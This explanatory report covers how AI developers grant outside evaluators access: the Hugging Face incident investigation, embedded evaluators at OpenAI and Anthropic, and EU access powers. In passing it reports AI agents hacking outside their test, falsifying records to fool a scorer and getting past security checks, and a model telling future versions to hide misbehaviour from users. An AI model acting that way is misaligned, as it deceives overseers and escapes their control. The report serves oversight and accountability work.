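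It is less clear whether the incident fits the deception category. Goyal and colleagues summarise the category as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, which would exclude the incident. The California State Assembly's analysis has a narrower exclusion, with the category covering behaviour "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That could include the incident, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The agents falsified records to fool a scorer they believed OpenAI was using, and they often reasoned about getting past OpenAI's automated security checks.

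However, according to Goodwin (2025), the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was small in scale and aimed at a test score. It has a reasonable case that it had no duty to report, but the statute is less clear on this than Goyal and colleagues suggest.

A report to the state office would have told the public little. Mayer Brown notes that the office's annual report contains only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Reporting the incident also would not, by itself, have given outsiders the right to read any transcripts.

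### Candour on the company's terms

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate when no law clearly required it. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and it supplied more data after the investigators showed that its first selection was incomplete. It also let them publish an account of the attack's purpose that differed from its own. OpenAI had less choice about admitting responsibility. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

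Goyal and colleagues emphasise the limits: three researchers, six days, seven agreed questions, no access to the main model, and the company's power to redact. The choice of questions probably did the most harm. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but not examine why staff let the test continue in June, who decided to resume it in July, or whether the fixes would work, which were the questions where OpenAI had the most to lose.

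An official investigator with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes, could have pursued all of them. But OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, and if it had investigated alone, the public would have had only its version of the agents' motives and the falsified records. Wijk and colleagues call the investigation an excellent precedent. They are right about the access, but a developer that also copied the scope could invite outsiders in after every incident without ever letting them examine its own decisions.

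## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff, and can look for problems before an incident. Outsiders who arrive afterward depend on the developer to find the evidence for them. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is hard to confirm. OpenAI's own staff saw a warning two weeks earlier and let the test continue, though an outsider with no stake in finishing it might have objected.

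In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. By early December OpenAI had agreements with four organisations and was in a public dispute with one of them over how much that organisation would be allowed to see.

### The promises and the first choice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in a September 12 essay urging AI companies to slow down that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Reuters quotes him as saying that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match him. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have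 "editorial independence".

Access and the freedom to publish are much more useful together than apart. If evaluators see everything but cannot publish, the developer gets a secret test, which the vendor in the worked example near the start was happy to run anyway. Evaluators who can publish anything but see little are in the same position as a customer with an account.

Both promises were also vague. A salesperson and an engineer who trains models are both employees, but they can see very different things. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", which don't necessarily include the evidence behind them.

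Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a joint group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, so Faculty is not strictly a third party. Faculty may still do a rigorous job, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report. But Anthropic had not yet decided what its evaluators could see or how they would report it.

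On September 18, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation is the hardest to write into a contract, because a developer can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back, without breaking any agreement.

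### Who approves the report

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. As recently as October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

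Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

This makes some sense, because a new firm is more likely to misread internal data or mishandle a secret. But an evaluator gains its freedom only after Anthropic has seen how it behaves, which gives a new firm a reason to be agreeable. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, its first embedded evaluator would be working under the stricter terms.

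OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This was an improvement on both the arrangement in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a trial of embedded evaluation during the summer.

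In that trial, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

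The trial is good evidence for putting evaluators inside AI companies. The two researchers found several new flaws in the monitoring system. An outsider who could only query a model would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so readers of the summary have to rely on OpenAI's claim.

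### What redaction left of METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn shows most clearly how redaction works when the evaluator has deep access. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, but the access was broadly similar. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. METR took no payment.

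Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because accurately describing some redactions would have revealed what Anthropic had redacted.

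In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It published the review in the month when Anthropic planned to go public, so the company had strong reasons to want a more favorable one.

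METR kept control of its conclusions under commercial pressure, roughly as Amodei had promised, but readers could not check those conclusions. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a sceptic would have to argue for a different interpretation without seeing that evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, the three say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time.

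Korbak and Balesni link their cases to contact with outsiders. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she says she reported within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

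Outsiders cannot judge who is right. OpenAI holds the messages and documents that might settle the question, and the three have an interest in presenting their conduct well. But the dismissals could harm embedded evaluation whoever is right. An employee who has seen METR's main contact lose his job will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator, unless they know what the rules allow. The letter asks OpenAI to set those rules out clearly.

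Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. The first fear proved wrong, since METR was among the evaluators OpenAI named the following month, but the second was more accurate.

### The agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for examining them. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

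In its post, OpenAI said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). It linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge AI companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the post did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

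The four evaluators' terms differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and its accompanying posts describe Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's. OpenAI's post is the main source for the other two.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Not given | Six weeks from early December | Not given |
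| Team | Six people | Not given | Size not given; OpenAI approves the members | Interpretability researchers, number not given |
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | What goes wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? |
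| Systems | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest names | Not given | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not given |
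| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing on unreleased models | Confidential information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Its conditions, the effect of redactions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under its general practice | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under its general practice |

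(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

METR's agreement gives it the most freedom within its subject. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for in the chosen training run, within agreed limits on access and resources. In August, by contrast, the outside investigators first had to agree on seven questions with OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the training run for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges, in a footnote to its announcement, that the scope is "less expansive" than an assessment METR had proposed in October.

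Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but it can publish results only for models the public already has. This restriction is odd because outsiders can send prompts to a released model themselves, but can learn about an internal one only from someone in Transluce's position. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, so OpenAI's managers do not make the final decision within the organisation. But the committee is part of OpenAI and has no evident duty to tell the public what it reads.

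Goodfire seems to be doing a different job from the others. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to debug a product is closer to consulting than to auditing.

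### What Apollo can tell the public

Apollo is looking for "subversion", in which a model secretly works against its developer's efforts to control it or later models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already published an example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

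OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff use them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Each will list the questions that it could not assess.

Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential to the pilot. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a gap in a report meant that Apollo found nothing, never looked or could not publish. In the earlier example of silent vendors, buyers put a silent vendor's harm at 59 on a scale of 0 to 100 when half of all vendors had an innocent reason for silence, and would put it at 76 if only a tenth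 did. A right to report refusals similarly removes some of the innocent explanations for silence. Some remain because OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and some of those refusals will be justified.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it in a statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

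Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down their work. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish that finding. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation confirming the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation and did not get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it must leave out the account itself.

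It is reasonable to let a company correct mistakes before they are published, since employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak about projects they know only slightly. But Apollo could have done that by giving OpenAI a right of reply. An attestation requirement lets OpenAI keep out a true statement by doing nothing. This matters less if Apollo has broad enough access to records to confirm most of what it hears for itself. If its access is narrow, it will need OpenAI's cooperation most often on the subjects where OpenAI has most to hide.

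### Employee-like access compared with an employee's

Transluce answers the question about the pledge by saying that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo describes its pilot as a step towards broader rights. METR wrote in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

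Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with people on OpenAI's approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about something their manager did therefore has no private way to raise it with Apollo, which is especially awkward so soon after the dismissals.

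OpenAI's handling of the June 27 warning before the Hugging Face attack is a useful case for judging these terms. An evaluator with the relevant monitoring records might have seen what the agents were doing, but the more serious failure was the decision to let the test continue. The reasons for that kind of decision are likely to be in messages between the staff on call, which none of the four can read, or remembered by people who may not be on the approved list.

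Access to training data and logs also matters for checking ordinary claims about models. TecnoAndroid cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that tests AI. If a model performs well in a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider without the training data can't tell whether the developer trained it to pass that particular test.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose four credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to act, but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. Korbak is harsher, calling the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

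### OpenAI's reasons for narrower terms

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The claim about standards is partly true, since almost nobody had done such work before 2026. But OpenAI could have adopted any of several existing proposals and chose narrower terms. More than 200 researchers had signed the September letter, METR had published detailed proposals in October, and the AI Evaluator Forum had a standard that Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions.

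The argument that this is only a first phase is stronger. Giving dozens of outsiders unrestricted access to the company in the first month would be rash, and a short trial can expose problems with the rules while they are still easy to change. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

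Leaks are also a danger, because an evaluator such as METR works with several competing developers and could unintentionally carry ideas between them. That risk justifies company laptops, background checks and a ban on taking documents home. It is a weaker reason to restrict conversations, since Apollo's evaluators will already see code and training data that a rival would value more than most of what an engineer might say casually. Slack access is harder to settle because a company's messages include personnel disputes, legal advice and customers' secrets, and few of them have anything to do with safety. OpenAI could probably let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss training runs and incidents without opening the rest.

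OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution. California's attorney general sued the company in the same week as the announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A published finding that OpenAI's models misbehave, or that its monitors miss misbehaviour, could become evidence in such a case. The agreement with Apollo forbids redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, so OpenAI could not openly give legal risk as its reason for cutting a passage. But information about monitoring failures will often also be confidential, and readers would be unable to tell whether OpenAI had cut it for that reason or because it was unfavourable.

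### The dispute with Apollo in December

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of the dispute, Meinke said OpenAI took the full scope of the assessment to mean one part of one model's training, reinforcement learning.

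Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said evaluators would have access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

Chen and Meinke may be describing the same offer. OpenAI's announcement had divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first. Chen may therefore regard the training run as a starting point, while Meinke fears Apollo will get nothing more. Neither has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, which makes their disagreement much harder to judge.

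If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can't do most of what OpenAI announced. Records of reinforcement learning are directly relevant to the first claim, because that is where a model might learn that subversion is rewarded, but they cover only one stage of training and one model. They provide almost no evidence about the third claim, which concerns how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo would need logs of that use to assess it. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion.

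Such a report would be better than false reassurance. Apollo did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, giving no verdict because it had too little time. But OpenAI could still truthfully say that Apollo had spent four months inside the company, and many people would remember that and forget that the report reached no conclusion.

### Does working inside make evaluators less independent?

The quarrel is evidence that an evaluator can stay independent after it starts working inside a company. Meinke publicly criticised OpenAI near the start of a four-month pilot, when Apollo most needed OpenAI's cooperation. METR contradicted part of Anthropic's risk report after 11 weeks of close contact with the company. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

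Evaluators still face pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that this kind of pressure had influenced their report, and they spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. An evaluator who spends four months there will also make friends and learn the company's way of describing its problems, and may start to consider working there. People in this small field already often move between evaluation groups and AI companies. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

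Familiarity also gives embedded evaluators much of their value, because someone who knows how a laboratory works is better at spotting what is missing from an account of it. Financial auditing has the same problem, and one common remedy is to rotate the auditors. Rotating AI evaluators would be difficult while so few organisations have the expertise. A ban on working for two developers at once would make it harder still, since each evaluator would depend on one company at a time and could not easily compare it with its rivals.

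The promise of better access later may influence evaluators more than friendship does. After seeing how they behave in the first phase, OpenAI will decide whether Transluce gets its deeper assessment in 2027 and whether Apollo's pilot leads to anything permanent. The September letter asked for protection from retaliation, but an evaluator would probably struggle to prove that OpenAI had withheld access in retaliation. If OpenAI doesn't renew Apollo's pilot, it can cite cost, security or a change of priorities, and outsiders will have no way to know whether Meinke's complaint was the reason.

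## European rules that require access

Apollo, METR and OpenAI's other embedded evaluators can work inside the company only while it agrees to have them. Two European Union laws take some of this choice away from companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, and most leading developers have signed a code that commits them to outside tests. The older Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit and share data with regulator-approved researchers.

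### The Commission's power to test a model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million under Article 101 for refusing access.

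The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page in its online guide to the AI Act, describes when the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model. The office may do so to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", especially after an alert from its scientific panel. A systemic risk is a danger from the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU. (The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.) The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

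Source code alone would reveal little about a language model, because most of what the model has learned is in its weights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access can also include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing.

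On paper, this is far more than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators. The Commission also chooses the experts. A developer may object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it has no veto. When the Commission assesses independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months. This rule is sensible but could be awkward to apply, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with developers.

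In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a developer to keep an unreleased model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The UK AI Security Institute had no such power when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the final safeguards.

Article 92 is meant for cases where ordinary questions have failed or a serious risk has come to light, and it does not require the AI Office to test every model, or even every dangerous one. It gives access to a regulator and its experts, who must protect business secrets, so the public may learn little of what they find. Europe relies on the Code of Practice for routine outside testing.

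### What the Code of Practice promises

The AI Act does not clearly require outside tests. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing". A developer could read that wording as permission to do all the testing itself.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, is firmer. Under its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large numbers of people.

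Evaluators should get "adequate" access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering support to rerun failed tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods, which is longer than most outside testers have had.

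A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, find that it scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer makes this judgement itself and may disregard minor increases in ability.

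This exception is reasonable for small updates. The Code mostly prevents developers from using it to avoid outside testing indefinitely by releasing a series of slightly more capable models, each compared with the one before. It does this by barring a model that skipped the full assessment from serving as the reference for the next one. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can be a reference even if no outsider ever tested it, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

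The second exception applies when the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then consider the extra uncertainty from the missing test when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty.

### How to comply while giving little access

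The exception for similarly safe models applies to each risk separately. If a developer is about to release a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at biology, it can leave biology out of the outside tests.

The developer still needs an evaluator for hacking. It opens a public call for 20 business days, but offers little money and asks for a strict confidentiality agreement. If every qualified organisation turns down these terms, the developer has failed to appoint an evaluator and could argue that the second exception applies, even though qualified evaluators exist and would have accepted a better offer.

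If somebody does accept, the developer still has a lot of discretion. Evaluators get the model's activations, gradients and raw output scores only "as appropriate", and the developer may weigh their requests against the risk of a leak. The developer could offer an API and a version without safeguards, and refuse everything else on security grounds. It could also allow eight business days instead of 20, because 20 is only an example and the suitable time depends partly on how new the testing method is. An evaluator running existing hacking tests would arguably need less time.

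Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels because the Code leaves this point open. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, also asked for more detail on external evaluations. The think tank interface had proposed requiring outside assessments unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code is close to this, but interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to reject a competent evaluator or appoint a weak one.

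The AI Office is the main check on such a developer. Before a release, signatories must report to it the access and resources they gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators supply this information directly. Signatories must also explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release. The AI Office can therefore see that an evaluator had eight days and API access, but it is unclear whether it would object, since the developer could defend each decision under the wording of the Code.

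### Access after release

The Code also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to each model already on sale, unless the model counts as similarly safe. This includes access to the most capable public version, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

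They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

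This is very close to the legal and technical safe harbours that American researchers asked for in 2024. It is much better for a researcher than a jailbreak bounty that forbids publication until the company consents. But it protects only the evaluators whom the developer admits under its own criteria. Other researchers still have to rely on an ordinary account and its terms of service.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

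Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 21 companies on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, but they can try to show compliance another way.

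The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. This makes the Code's loose wording more important, because a developer that satisfies it can expect little further enforcement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, adds that the AI Office asked developers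 what access they gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. These questions are useful because a developer can comply with the Code's rules on access and then ignore the results.

The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent more questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission can demand almost any record once it knows of an incident, but it had learned of some cases from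 the press, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the models were still in testing when they broke out. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped from its test and affected the EU market. This reading is convenient for the Commission, but Article 55 gives it some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. A narrower reading would leave a serious gap, because the Act would protect the public from a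 dangerous model only once it was on sale.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' answers arrived on November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had apparently not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models.

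### Audits and data under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has been in force longer, so there has been more time to see how such rights work. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. The Commission designated the first of these in April 2023.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", whereas New York's bias audits don't include a verdict. If the verdict is not "positive", the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report but can remove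 confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024.

The audits check whether a platform has met its legal duties, which include assessing the risks it creates for users and society. An auditor can easily confirm that the platform wrote an assessment, but judging its quality is much harder because the law doesn't set a precise standard.

Article 40 gives researchers two rights. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 29, 2025, they can also apply for data that only the platform holds, such as records of what its algorithms recommended. The procedure for this non-public data has several steps:

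1. The researcher applies to a national regulator through an EU portal. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether to approve the application. It has 80 working days, or about four months.
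3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data and a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on one of two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

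The results so far come mainly from the simpler right to public data, and they are discouraging. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. On December 5 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers. X's terms of service banned them from collecting public data independently, and its own application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. (The other two breaches concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.)

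The fine shows that a regulator can act when terms of service block research, though no regulator has done so for chatbots. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost two years before the fine. OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less time, between February 2025 and June 2026. An AI developer that obstructed evaluators for two years could have replaced the model several times before it paid a fine.

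### What AI rules could borrow

Article 40 is useful mainly because a regulator decides which researchers qualify and whether a trade secret claim is good enough. Under the Code of Practice, the developer makes both decisions first, and the AI Office may question them later.

| Route | Who chooses the tester | What the tester can get | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Up to weights, source code and everything employees can use | The Commission can use them to order changes or impose fines |
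| Code of Practice, before release | The developer | "Adequate" access, with 20 business days as an example | The developer reports the results to the AI Office |
| Code of Practice, after release | The developer, under published criteria | Free access to the released model, its reasoning and its least restricted version | Evaluators can publish, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days |
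| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | Relevant data and premises | The platform publishes the report without confidential parts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40, non-public data | A national regulator | The data named in the request | Researchers must publish free of charge |

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right like the one in the last row. If lawmakers added one, they would have to change the procedure, which works for platform researchers because they mostly need existing records and can say in advance which ones. AI evaluators also need to run new experiments and often don't know what they are looking for until they see something odd, so a fixed list of data approved four months earlier would not be enough.

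The Digital Services Act covers chatbots only in part. It regulates search engines and services that carry, store or publish what their users provide. A chatbot that writes a private answer for one person doesn't fit these categories well. But when a chatbot is built into a large platform, the platform's duties under the Act can apply. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over its Grok tool after sexualised fake images spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

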